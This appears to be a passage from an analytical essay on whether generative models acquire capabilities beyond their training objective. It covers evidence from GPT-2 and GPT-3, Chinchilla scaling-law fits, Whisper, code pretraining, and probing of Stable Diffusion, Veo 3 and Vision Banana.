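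This supports premise 1 at least as much as premise 3. GPT-2 learned its French from text in its training data, and the prompts also contained a few example translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) similarly found more than 30 million translated sentence pairs in the training data of PaLM, a much larger Google model that was not built as a translator. But anyone who forecast GPT-2's abilities from OpenAI's description of the data would have predicted no French.

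Copying explains little of GPT-2's other results. On average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in common language-modelling tests also appeared in WebText, the data GPT-2 was trained on, while 5.9% appeared in the tests' own training sets. GPT-2 also predicted unseen WebText pages about as well as the pages it had trained on, which would not happen if it had mainly memorised them.

### GPT-3 and addition

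Arithmetic is a better test for memorisation, because a researcher can generate problems that probably never appeared on the web. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of the same basic design, the largest being GPT-3, and gave each one 2,000 random problems of each type. They mostly tested the models "few-shot", which here means putting 50 solved examples in the prompt without changing the weights. An answer counted only if every digit was right.

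| Weights in the model | Two-digit additions correct |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0% |
| 350 million | 4.1% |
| 760 million | 3.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9% |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9% |
| 13 billion | 55.5% |
| 175 billion | 100% |

GPT-3 also solved 80.2% of three-digit additions and 94.2% of three-digit subtractions. It solved only about a quarter of the four-digit problems, a tenth of the five-digit ones and 29.2% of two-digit multiplications. With an instruction but no solved examples, it got 76.9% of two-digit additions right.

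Brown and colleagues then searched the training data for the three-digit problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, a mistake that people make when calculating but that a lookup table would not produce, so the researchers concluded that the model was attempting the calculation.

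Even so, GPT-3 had not learned the textbook procedure, which works equally well for any number of digits. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that language models' accuracy on arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the numbers in the problem occur in text. GPT-3 could add some long numbers that people often type, such as 12345678 and 87654321, but failed on less familiar ones. One reason is that it reads numbers as tokens, which can split a long number in unpredictable places. GPT-3's arithmetic therefore lies somewhere between memory and a general method. Premise 3 holds in a weaker form, in which training finds procedures that work well where data are plentiful and break down elsewhere.

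Results were more mixed when GPT-3 had to rearrange or clean up the letters in a word. After 100 examples in the prompt, it could remove random punctuation from inside a word about two-thirds of the time, though it almost never managed this from an instruction alone. Such puzzles are rare on the web, so Brown and colleagues suggested that the model was learning the task from the prompt. At no model size could GPT-3 reliably reverse the letters of a word. This is easy for a child, but the model reads words in chunks and has to work out the letters inside them. A forecaster who ranked tasks by how hard people find them would have rated reversing a word much easier than three-digit subtraction.

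### A formula for the loss

The loss changes far more regularly with scale than these scores do. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data and computing power. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, who trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

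L is the loss in nats per token after training, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, and it estimates the text's entropy. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

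In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's graphs, refitted the formula, and found that the published constants were wrong.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

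One of the lead authors confirmed that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them. The paper had also rounded β to 0.28, which alone inflated the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The original constants implied that developers should train on about 70 tokens per weight, but the corrected constants imply about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind had used for its own model, Chinchilla.

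For example, Chinchilla has N = 70 billion and D = 1.4 trillion. Under the corrected constants, N^α is about 5,900, so the size term is 482.01/5,900, or about 0.08. D^β is about 27,700, so the data term is 2,085.43/27,700, or about 0.075. Adding E gives a loss of about 1.97.

| Training run | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original constants | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
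| Chinchilla, corrected constants | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 175 billion weights, 300 billion tokens | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's weights and tokens | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

The third row uses GPT-3's size and the 300 billion training tokens that the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) reports for it. On DeepMind's data, such a model would do worse than Chinchilla because it would be trained on too little text, even though it has two and a half times as many weights. The model in the last row would need about a hundred times Chinchilla's computing power and would lower the loss by about 4%.

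Even the corrected formula is less certain far beyond the data. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, looked for other constants that match the same training runs equally well. In an artificial example, they compared two curves whose fitting errors were within 1% of the lowest possible. When extended to 300 times the largest run, the curves differed by a factor of about 75 in the computing power needed to reach a given loss. On four published sets of training runs, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard method's answer differed by factors of 14 to 146. A popular alternative method fits parabolas to models trained with equal computing power. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) traces extrapolation errors in this method to poorly designed experiments. Errors in counting a model's weights can also affect the fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal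 Scaling* (2025) found that multiplying every count by the same factor changes little except A, while a systematic bias in the counts shifts the exponent α.

Even perfect constants would not tell a forecaster whether the next model can add.

### Many small skills

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed how loss could fall smoothly while skills arrive suddenly. They assume that a network learns separate pieces, called quanta, and learns the most frequently useful ones first. Each quantum is either learned or not, and lowers the loss only on the tokens where it helps.

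Number the quanta from most to least used, and suppose that quantum k helps on a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^(1+s), where s is a positive number. If each one lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens where it helps, then after a network has learned the first n, the remaining excess loss comes from all the others:

excess loss ∝ Σ 1/k^(1+s) over all k > n ≈ 1/(s × n^s)

If the number of quanta a network can hold is proportional to its number of weights N, the excess loss falls as 1/N^s, the same form as the size term in the scaling law. With s = 0.35, a network that can hold ten times as many quanta has about 45% as much excess loss. Each skill switches on at a particular point, but the curve is smooth because it combines thousands of small drops.

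The researchers built an artificial task where this happens. Each input specified one of many small puzzles, and solving it meant determining whether a certain few digits contained an odd or even number of ones. Some puzzles appeared far more often than others, following the formula above. Small networks learned the puzzles one at a time in sudden steps, generally starting with the common ones, while the average loss fell smoothly. In real language models, the researchers found some tokens whose loss dropped suddenly as models grew and many others whose loss fell gradually. They suggested that predicting the second kind depends on several quanta.

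The theory also predicts that if a network needs some minimum number of examples of a quantum to learn it, the number of quanta it learns grows as D^(1/(1+s)), and the excess loss falls as 1/D^(s/(1+s)). The data exponent, β, should then be smaller than the size exponent, α. The corrected α of about 0.35 implies a β of about 0.26, but the corrected β is about 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. The original, mistaken constants came closer to the prediction. The simplest version of the theory therefore does not match the best available fit to DeepMind's data, though the idea that networks learn common skills first does not depend on these exact exponents.

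GPT-3's arithmetic fits that idea only loosely. Two-digit addition does improve sharply between 6.7 and 175 billion weights, but part of the jump may come from the scoring, since an answer with one wrong digit scored zero. Henighan and colleagues measured the probability that models in the same family gave to correct answers, and found that the loss improved smoothly with size. They still saw learning happen in stages when they asked for the first and second presidents of the United States. The smallest models gave almost no weight to the right names. Larger ones identified the question as being about presidents but favoured George Washington both times, and only the largest answered both questions correctly. A skill such as answering questions about presidents may consist of several pieces that networks learn at different sizes.

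### Whisper and the sounds behind the speech

OpenAI's Whisper turns recorded speech into text, and as a product it is much closer to a picture generator than GPT-3 is. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio with accompanying transcripts (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). They also trained it to translate speech into English, identify the language and detect whether anyone was speaking, so it was never quite a single-task system, but they did not train it to recognise the sound of a dog or a siren.

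Gong, Khurana and colleagues (2023) found in *Whisper-AT* that Whisper transcribes speech well in noise, yet its internal signals carry a great deal of information about what the noise is. They left Whisper's weights unchanged and trained a small network to label 527 kinds of sound from those signals. The network tagged sounds well and added less than 1% to the computation. Their explanation is that Whisper processes speech differently depending on the background noise, so information about the noise helps it transcribe the words.

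In *Investigating the Emergent Audio Classification Ability of ASR Foundation Models*, Ma, Liusie and colleagues (2023) classified sounds using Whisper's ordinary text output, with no extra network. They played Whisper a sound and compared the probabilities it assigned to different descriptions, such as one naming a dog and one naming a siren. With a correction for its general bias towards some words, Whisper beat earlier zero-shot systems by an average of 9% across eight sound datasets. Web subtitles sometimes contain notes such as "applause" or "music", so Whisper's training transcripts probably gave it some practice at labelling sounds.

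In *Prompting the Hidden Talent of Web-Scale Speech Models for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Peng, Yan and colleagues (2023) got Whisper to translate out of English, although OpenAI had trained it to translate only into English. Asking for a translation in the usual way did not work well, so they labelled the English speech as being in the target language and asked for a transcript, which came out as a translation. Across three tasks that Whisper had not been trained for, their prompts improved performance by 10 to 45% over the default prompts. An evaluator who used only the documented commands would have missed the skill, so premise 4 can depend on somebody finding an unusual prompt that works.

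### Whether code teaches anything besides code

Code records careful step-by-step reasoning, so if premise 3 is right, training on it might improve reasoning in ordinary language. Early evidence came from OpenAI's programming model, Codex. In *Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (2022), Madaan and colleagues found that Codex could lay out the steps of everyday activities better than ordinary language models when the problem was written as a Python program. But OpenAI had made Codex by training a GPT-3 model further on code, so the everyday knowledge could have come from GPT-3's original training text.

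Researchers have tested the effect of code by training otherwise similar models on different amounts of it. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights. Compared with text-only pretraining, their best recipe with code raised scores by a relative 8.2% on natural-language reasoning and 4.2% on world knowledge. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) found that more code helped with mathematics and with turning sentences into formal structures. But it could hurt performance on grammar, word forms and world knowledge, even in some cases where the amount of ordinary text stayed the same.

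The two studies' results differ on world knowledge, but they used different data, tests and training recipes, so neither settles the question. Their results are closer on structured reasoning. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested which property of code is responsible by training existing models further on code with various parts scrambled. Damaging the code's structure reduced performance more than damaging its meaning, and pseudocode sometimes worked as well as real code. Because the experiment covered only later training, it can't show what pretraining on code does by itself. Together, the results suggest that skills transfer from code to other subjects, but only by a few per cent and mainly to subjects with a similar structure.

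### Deliberate training on many tasks

Someone who doubts premise 3 can accept all of these results and still object to the usual evidence for it, the breadth of today's chatbots. Developers of the 2025 and 2026 models used instruction tuning, and also reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and software tool use, so the breadth of these models is weak evidence of what prediction alone would have produced.

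Training after pretraining can matter a lot, as tests of arithmetic show. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) found that models with more than 30 billion weights did little better than models of that size, and that the 120-billion-weight version of Galactica did no better than the 30-billion version. ChatGPT, which had been further trained with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, did far better than models with 175 billion weights, though it may have been smaller than they were.

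Testing recent models before their later training does not fully solve the problem, because developers now also put exercises and worked solutions into the pretraining data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared older and newer pretrained models on general knowledge and school mathematics, and found that the newer ones scored higher for the same computing power. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers gave every model the same extra practice on the relevant kind of task, apparently because the newer models had already had more of it.

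GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 avoid most of this difficulty, since OpenAI chose their data for quality and variety and did not aim at particular tests. They show that training only to predict text can produce usable skill at reading and short sums, and weak skill at translation, but they cannot show that it would also produce the reasoning of current systems.

The most useful experiments for finding where a skill came from separate the stages of training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. The trained models did better with one attempt at a problem, but with many attempts, often hundreds, the models without this training solved as many problems or more. In these cases reinforcement learning mostly made the model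 more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. However, the pretrained models had probably seen plenty of deliberately chosen mathematics, so the finding doesn't show that the skill came from ordinary web text.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed that doubt by training small models entirely on artificial reasoning problems, whose difficulty and subject matter they controlled at each stage. Reinforcement learning added new ability, but only on problems somewhat harder than those the model had already mastered. It extended a skill to a new kind of setting only if pretraining had included some material from that setting, though about 1% of the data could be enough. If large models behave the same way, even sparse coverage of a subject in web data can determine which skills a modest amount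 of later training can bring out, including skills the model didn't show before that training.

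## What image and video generators can do besides making pictures

Text and speech models answer in words, but a picture generator that can tell a Samoyed from other white dogs has no obvious way to show it. Its training also rewards that knowledge only weakly, because most of the information in a picture is texture. Drawing systems are therefore a harder test than text predictors for premise 3 (training finds such skills) and premise 4 (users can reach them). Early tests avoided the access problem by looking inside the network.

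### Image GPT

In 2020, Chen, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI used the network design of GPT-2 to treat pictures as if they were text in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*. They shrank each image to as little as 32 by 32 pixels, reduced its colours to a palette of 512, laid the pixels out in a single row, and trained the network to predict each pixel from the ones before it. The network, Image GPT, received no labels, and its design did not encode which pixels lay above or below one another.

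The researchers used a linear probe to find out what Image GPT had learned. They left the network's weights unchanged and trained one simple layer to name the object in a picture from the network's internal signals. Because the layer can only add up weighted signals, it scores well only if the network has already separated the kinds of object fairly cleanly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories, the probe got 96.3% right, compared with 94% for a probe of a standard network trained on labelled photographs. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the largest Image GPT reached 72.0%, while the best competing network trained without labels reached 76.5% with about one-eighteenth as many weights.

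The probe's accuracy rose as the pixel-prediction loss fell and as the models got larger. On ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, accuracy was 41.9% for a model with 76 million weights and 60.3% for one with 1.4 billion. Larger models were also more accurate than smaller ones with the same loss, which is further evidence that the loss alone is a poor guide to what a generator has learned.

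Signals from the middle of the network were the most useful for naming objects, and they became less useful towards the output. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers build a description of the whole picture and the later ones use it to guess one pixel. If so, the layers closest to a generator's output are a bad place to look for its knowledge.

These results support premise 3, though the probe itself learned from labelled examples. They provide little support for premise 4. Image GPT took no text and could only continue a picture, so nobody could ask it what an object was.

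### Turning a generator into a classifier

A text-to-image model does take text, and Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, used this to get answers out of Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator, without any further training. If a caption fits a picture, the model's estimate of the noise should be slightly better. The method therefore goes as follows:

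1. Take a photograph and a list of possible captions, one for each category.
2. Add random noise of a random strength to the photograph.
3. Have the network estimate the noise once for each caption, and record the squared error each time.
4. Repeat with new noise, average the errors for each caption, and choose the caption with the lowest average.

The justification is Bayes' theorem. If every caption is equally likely beforehand, the best caption is the one under which the model would give the picture the highest probability. Nobody can calculate that probability exactly for a diffusion model, but the average error gives an approximate value for its logarithm. With Eᵢ for the average error under caption i, the method gives:

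probability of caption i = exp(−Eᵢ) / Σ exp(−Eⱼ) over all captions j

The noise has to be the same for every caption, as Li and colleagues show with a photograph of a Great Pyrenees, a large white dog. The error varied widely from one noise sample to the next, but the difference between the errors for "Great Pyrenees" and "Samoyed" was much steadier. When they used only one noise level, a moderate one worked best. This fits Choi and colleagues' finding that networks learn recognisable content mainly at moderate noise.

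The table compares the method with two versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The last column is for an ordinary classifier that Li and colleagues trained on pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test | Stable Diffusion's errors | Small CLIP model | Large CLIP model | Classifier trained on Stable Diffusion's drawings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
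| Breeds of pet | 87.3 | 85.4 | 94.6 | 31.3 |
| ImageNet | 61.4 | 58.2 | 76.8 | 18.9 |
| Dishes of food | 77.7 | 81.1 | 92.7 | 12.6 |
| Types of aircraft | 26.4 | 19.3 | 42.3 | 9.4 |

The comparison with CLIP is rough because the models trained on different data. The gap between the results from the errors and those from the drawings is more informative, because both come from the same generator. Li and colleagues think the classifier trained on drawings relied on features that real photographs don't share. Whatever the reason, someone who studied only the pictures would have recovered much less of what Stable Diffusion had learned about dogs.

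Memorisation of the test pictures is unlikely to explain the result. Stable Diffusion's developers had filtered its training images for size, attractiveness and decency, and only 0.9% of the pet photographs and 3.4% of the ImageNet ones would have passed. Most of the others were too small. But the training data surely contained many other captioned pictures of dogs, so the result may need only what Chollet calls local generalization.

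Chollet had also warned that image classifiers rely on texture as a shortcut. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) tested for this with pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. People go by the shape about 96% of the time, while most ordinary classifiers favour the texture. Google's diffusion model Imagen went by the shape 99% of the time, and Stable Diffusion 93%. This may be partly because diffusion models learn to remove noise, and heavy noise destroys texture before outlines. That can't be the whole reason, because Parti, which generates images by predicting tokens instead of removing noise, scored 92%.

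Generators are worse at relations between objects. Li and colleagues used a test with pairs of captions made of the same words, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The model has to match both captions to the right pictures. Stable Diffusion did this for 38.5% of the pairs, the large CLIP model for 33.0%, and people for 89.5%, where random guessing would give 25%. On pairs that differed only in a verb, preposition or similar word, Stable Diffusion scored 29.2%. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) tested a simpler skill, matching attributes such as colours to the right objects, and found that Imagen and Stable Diffusion could do it but CLIP could not.

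This evidence for premise 4 is limited because the method needs the network's noise estimates, which a customer of a drawing website never receives. The method is also slow. Even after dropping unlikely captions early, Li and colleagues needed 18 seconds to classify one pet photo and about 1,000 seconds for one ImageNet picture.

### Asking Veo for answers

In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested Google's video generator, Veo 3, using only the public service available to paying customers. They gave Veo a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and it produced an eight-second video. To get an outline drawing of a photograph, for example, they asked for the edges of all objects to turn into black lines and everything else to fade away.

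"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" (September 2025) reports on 18,384 videos. Of these, 744 came from 62 tasks that the researchers tried twelve times each, judging each video's success by eye. The other 17,640 came from seven tasks that they measured more carefully, most of which they also gave to the earlier Veo 2. The table shows some of the 62 tasks.

| Task | Successes in 12 tries |
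|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 12 |
| Show two robot hands opening a jar | 12 |
| Trace the edges in a photograph | 11 |
| Show what a rock does when a hand lets go of it in water | 10 |
| Fill in a 4×4 sudoku | 8 |
| Show objects falling on the Moon | 6 |
| Cover each object in a photograph with its own colour | 4 |
| Take a mouse through a maze to some cheese | 2 |
| Add colour to a photograph | 1 |
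| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 |

According to Wiedemer and colleagues, Google had not trained Veo for any of the perception tasks except removing noise, but outsiders can't check how often web videos show similar tasks. Veo probably didn't solve the sudoku itself, because the service first passes each prompt through a language model that can work out the answer.

The researchers take any success rate above zero as a sign that Veo has the ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it is reliable. The first rule is lenient, because a single success in twelve is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 38% (95% confidence interval), and on some tasks it could be luck.

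Two of the failures resemble the pictures discussed earlier, which makes the failures easier to interpret. Veo 3 showed a falling glass that did not break when it hit the floor and then set itself upright. When prompted to show a hand solving equations on a blackboard, it produced meaningless writing. Both are consistent with pixel prediction putting little pressure on a network to learn mechanics or mathematics. But Veo 3 came out in mid-2025, so its failures are weak evidence about the generators of late 2026.

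The next table compares Veo with other systems on the measured tasks. In every row, Veo had ten tries at each picture, and the researchers counted the best one.

| Task | Veo 3 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trace edges in 50 street and outdoor photographs | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialist |
| Cover each object in 50 photographs with its own colour | 0.74 | 0.73 for Google's image generator Nano Banana |
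| Line up between one and nine animals without losing any | Up to 93% | 69% for guessing the number |
| Move a dot through a 5×5 maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

The edge score combines the share of true edges that the system found with the share of its edges that were true, and a perfect score is 1. Some of the lines counted as Veo's errors were real edges around leaves and tyre treads that the test's makers had not drawn, so the score somewhat understates its skill.

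For the second task, segmentation, the researchers divided the area where Veo's patch overlapped the correct one by the total area the two covered, then averaged the results over objects. They had picked easy photographs with one to three large objects. The score of 0.74 is also for the best frame of the best video. An eight-second video at 24 frames per second has 192 frames, so ten videos provide 1,920 frames to choose from, and choosing the best one requires already knowing the right answer.

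Three people rated Veo 3's photo edits. They found that it preserved details and textures well but tended to move the camera or animate people without being asked.

### Ten tries and one try

For the mazes, a program checked every frame to make sure that the dot had not crossed a wall and that the goal had not moved. The improvement from 14% to 78% between Veo 2 and Veo 3, which Google announced about five months apart, is large. What it means for someone who asks once depends on a short calculation. If each try has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is:

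1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

If 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.78, then p is about 0.14. A generator that fails about six times out of seven would therefore have about a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The same calculation for Veo 2 gives a success rate of about 1.5% per try.

Veo 3's average success rate on a single try could be anywhere from 14% to 78%, depending on how much the mazes differ in difficulty. If they were all equally hard, the rate would be 14%. If Veo 3 solved half the mazes 40% of the time and the other half 8% of the time, it would still reach 78% within ten tries, but its single-try average would be 24%. In the most extreme case, it would solve 78% of the mazes every time and the rest never, so its single-try average would also be 78%.

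Wiedemer and colleagues show the single-try result for the 5×5 mazes only as a point on a graph. The nearest figure they give as a number is for the mouse-and-cheese maze, where 2 of 12 videos (17%) succeeded. That is close to the bottom of the range, but it comes from a single maze of a different kind.

Allowing ten tries can also raise the score of a system with no skill. In the animal-counting task, a system that guessed a number from one to nine at random would be right at least once in ten tries 69% of the time, as in the table. Veo 3's 93% corresponds to about 23% per try if the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. That is better than the 11% expected from guessing, but still far from reliable counting.

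For a user, the ten-try figure matters more than the one-try figure only if they can recognise a good answer. Anybody can see that a dot has gone through a wall, so a user can make ten videos and keep one that works. To pick out a correct edge map, the user would need to have the correct map already. For a forecaster, the ten-try figure is also a clue to what later training could do, because Yue, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often makes a model reliable at things it previously did only occasionally. Wiedemer and colleagues compare Veo 3 to a language model before instruction tuning.

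Repeated tries don't help when a model makes the same mistake every time. In one task, Veo was shown an object before and after a change and had to apply the same change to another object. Veo 3 often copied changes of colour or size, but on reflections and rotations it scored below the 33% expected from guessing, because it tended to flip or turn the object around the wrong axis. Taking the most common of ten answers lowered that score further. The researchers describe the successes at mazes and patterns as early visual reasoning. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since tested that idea with a harder set of problems.

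### The wording of the prompt

Wiedemer and colleagues measured the effect of prompt wording using a task with one clear right answer. They gave Veo a grid of 10 by 16 cells with a pattern on the left half, and it had to complete the mirror image on the right. A video counted as a success only if every cell was correct. They tried ten wordings on 25 familiar shapes, such as letters and wine glasses, and on 25 random patterns.

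| Instruction, in outline | Shapes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Instantly reflect the pattern along the central, vertical axis and leave the existing part alone | 48% | 68% |
| Reflect the pattern along the central, vertical axis | 28% | 40% |
| Fill in cells one by one until the pattern is symmetrical | 32% | 12% |
| You are a master symmetry solver; fill in the right side to mirror the left | 24% | 8% |
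| Make a smooth, realistic animation that completes the pattern | 12% | 4% |
| A timelapse of a professional artist drawing a symmetrical pattern | 8% | 20% |

One picture out of 25 changes a score by four percentage points, so small differences in the table mean little. The gaps between the best and worst wordings, 40 points for shapes and 64 for random patterns, are far too large to be due to chance. Asking for a realistic animation is a sensible way to prompt a video generator, but an evaluator who tried only that wording would have concluded that Veo 3 could hardly do the task.

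Much of the difference seems to come from Veo's training to make lively videos. It tends to keep changing the scene after finishing the task, which spoils a correct answer. Adding the word "instantly" to the prompt helped on some tasks, as did giving Veo something else to move, such as a spinning colour wheel in a corner. The segmentation score rose from 0.66 to 0.74 when the researchers asked for a green background instead of a white one. They suggest this is because so many videos use green screens.

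Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that their scores are lower bounds on what Veo can do, since a better prompt may always exist. This is right about its latent capability. Forecasters also need to know what an ordinary user would get, and many of the same scores overestimate this because they come from carefully chosen prompts, several tries and sometimes the best frame.

### Answers written in colour

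Veo 3 failed at one task that matters for the next study, colouring a scene by distance. Given a colour scale at the side of the picture, it could do little more than separate the foreground from the background. Prompting alone can't show whether a model that fails this way lacks information about distances or only fails to follow the colour scale.

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (April 2026), Gabeur, Long and colleagues tried to separate the two by teaching the format. They took Nano Banana Pro, a Google image generator more advanced than the Nano Banana in the Veo study, and continued its training on its original mixture of data with a small share of new examples added. In each new example, the request was a visual task and the answer was a coloured picture. They named the result Vision Banana.

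For some tasks, the prompt can specify the colours, such as red for all the cats and yellow for everything else. The model draws that picture, and a short program assigns each pixel to the nearest named colour. If the task is to mark each cat separately, nobody can name the colours in advance because nobody knows how many cats there are. The model then picks its own colours, and the program groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and discards tiny specks.

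Distance is harder because it has no upper limit, while a screen has a limited range of colours. Gabeur and colleagues first squeeze the distance d, in metres, onto a scale from 0 to 1. With the constants they chose, their formula simplifies to:

position on the scale = 1 − 1/(1 + d/10)²

On the scale, a point 1 metre away gets 0.17, one at 4 metres 0.49, one at 10 metres 0.75 and one at 100 metres 0.99. Nearly half of the scale therefore covers the first four metres, where a robot's hand would need the most precision. Each position on the scale corresponds to a colour on a path from black to white through bright colours such as red and blue, which gives many more distinguishable steps than a range of greys would. Because every colour on the path stands for exactly one distance, a program can turn the finished picture back into metres. When one of the researchers photographed the temple Kinkaku-ji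 in Kyoto with a phone, the colour at one point of the model's answer converted to 13.71 metres, compared with 12.87 metres on Google Maps.

For two of their tests, the researchers added a separate language model to interpret the request or to decide whether the object was in the picture. The next table omits those two tests. Its third column shows the best competing systems that were not trained on the dataset in question.

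| Test | Vision Banana | Best competitor | Specialist trained on the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label every pixel of a street scene (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 |
| Mark the object that a phrase describes (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with a language model) | 83.8 |
| Estimate distance, four datasets | 0.929 | 0.918 (Depth Anything 3) | – |
| Estimate distance, six datasets | 0.882 | 0.823 (UniK3D) | – |

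SAM 3 is a specialist segmentation system from Meta, and Depth Anything 3 and UniK3D are specialist systems for estimating distance. The first two rows show overlap with the correct areas on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two show the share of pixels whose estimated distance was within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance.

Gabeur and colleagues call these results "zero-shot transfer" because Vision Banana had not trained on the datasets used for testing. It had trained on the tasks themselves, so its results were not zero-shot in the sense that Veo's were. On street scenes, it also scores more than 14 points below the specialist trained on Cityscapes.

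Vision Banana's lead in estimating distance is narrow and uneven. Depth Anything 3 did better on two of the four datasets, and most of Vision Banana's advantage comes from a single set of indoor scenes, where it scored 0.917 and Depth Anything 3 scored 0.838. On nuScenes, a set of pictures taken from cars, Vision Banana scored 0.643 and UniK3D scored 0.840. However, the specialist models had the advantage of being trained with camera details such as focal length. Vision Banana didn't have those details, and it learned the task entirely from computer-generated scenes, without any real photographs with measured distances.

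### Whether the skills were already there

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that Nano Banana Pro already had the understanding it needed and that the tuning only made it usable. As evidence, they note that the new examples made up a very small share of the data and that Vision Banana still drew about as well as before. Human judges preferred its pictures to Nano Banana Pro's 53.5% of the time, and its edits 47.8% of the time. Learning which colour stands for which distance is a much smaller task than building a skill from nothing, which usually takes many examples and large changes to the weights. Such changes tend to damage what a network could already do.

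This reasoning assumes that a small share was also a small amount. Gabeur and colleagues describe the ratio only as "very low" and don't give the number of examples. If the tuning had used 100 million pictures, 1% of them would have been a million worked answers, enough to teach a network a good deal.

The argument from picture quality is weaker still. The researchers kept the original data in the mixture to stop the model from forgetting how to draw, so its drawing would probably have survived even if the visual skills had been entirely new. The win rates show that the tuning did no harm, but not how much the model learned from it.

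Part of Vision Banana's skill at segmentation may have come from other Google models, which had marked up the web photographs used in the tuning. That can't explain its skill at judging distance, because those tuning examples came from computer-generated scenes and the tests used real photographs. Geometry alone can't determine how far away something is in a single picture, because a toy car close to the camera can look the same as a real one further off. The network also has to know how large things usually are. Computer-generated scenes can teach some of this, but the web pictures used to train an image generator show a far greater variety of objects.

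Vision Banana also combined skills that its tuning had not combined. The researchers had trained it to colour in simple categories and, as a separate task, to find objects from longer descriptions. Afterwards it could also follow descriptions in the colouring task, colouring "the patterns on the wall" or only the crescent-shaped croissants. It is hard to see how a network that had learned only a colour code could do that.

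A more direct test would be to give the same examples to a network of the same size that had never learned to draw. If it did much worse, the difference would have to come from the earlier training. Gabeur and colleagues report no such comparison. Li and colleagues provide partial evidence, because they used Stable Diffusion to recognise breeds of dog without changing any of its weights, but they did not test distance. Even if Nano Banana Pro had all of these skills before the tuning, it might not have learned them from pictures, because Google develops the Nano Banana models as part of Gemini, its family of language models.

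## Whether the breadth comes from pictures or from language models, and where it stops

If Nano Banana Pro learned the usual size of a car from text, Vision Banana's skill at judging distance is weaker evidence about what a network can learn from pictures. The same doubt applies to many current generators, because they contain a language model or call one. The source of a skill matters more to someone forecasting a planned generator without a language model than to a customer who only wants to know what a product can do. It also determines how far the picture results support premise 3.

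### How a language model gets into a picture generator

One route is a text encoder, a network that converts the caption into lists of numbers that the image network uses as it removes noise. Another is a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands the user's request before passing it on. The third is joint training, in which a single network learns from both text and images using the same weights. A product can combine these routes.

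The routes differ in what they can pass on. A text encoder processes only the caption, so it carries no information about a photograph that the user supplies. A rewriter can work out an answer and add it to the prompt, but only if the answer can be put into words. Joint training can mix knowledge from text and knowledge from pictures in the same weights, so tests of the finished product can hardly separate the two.

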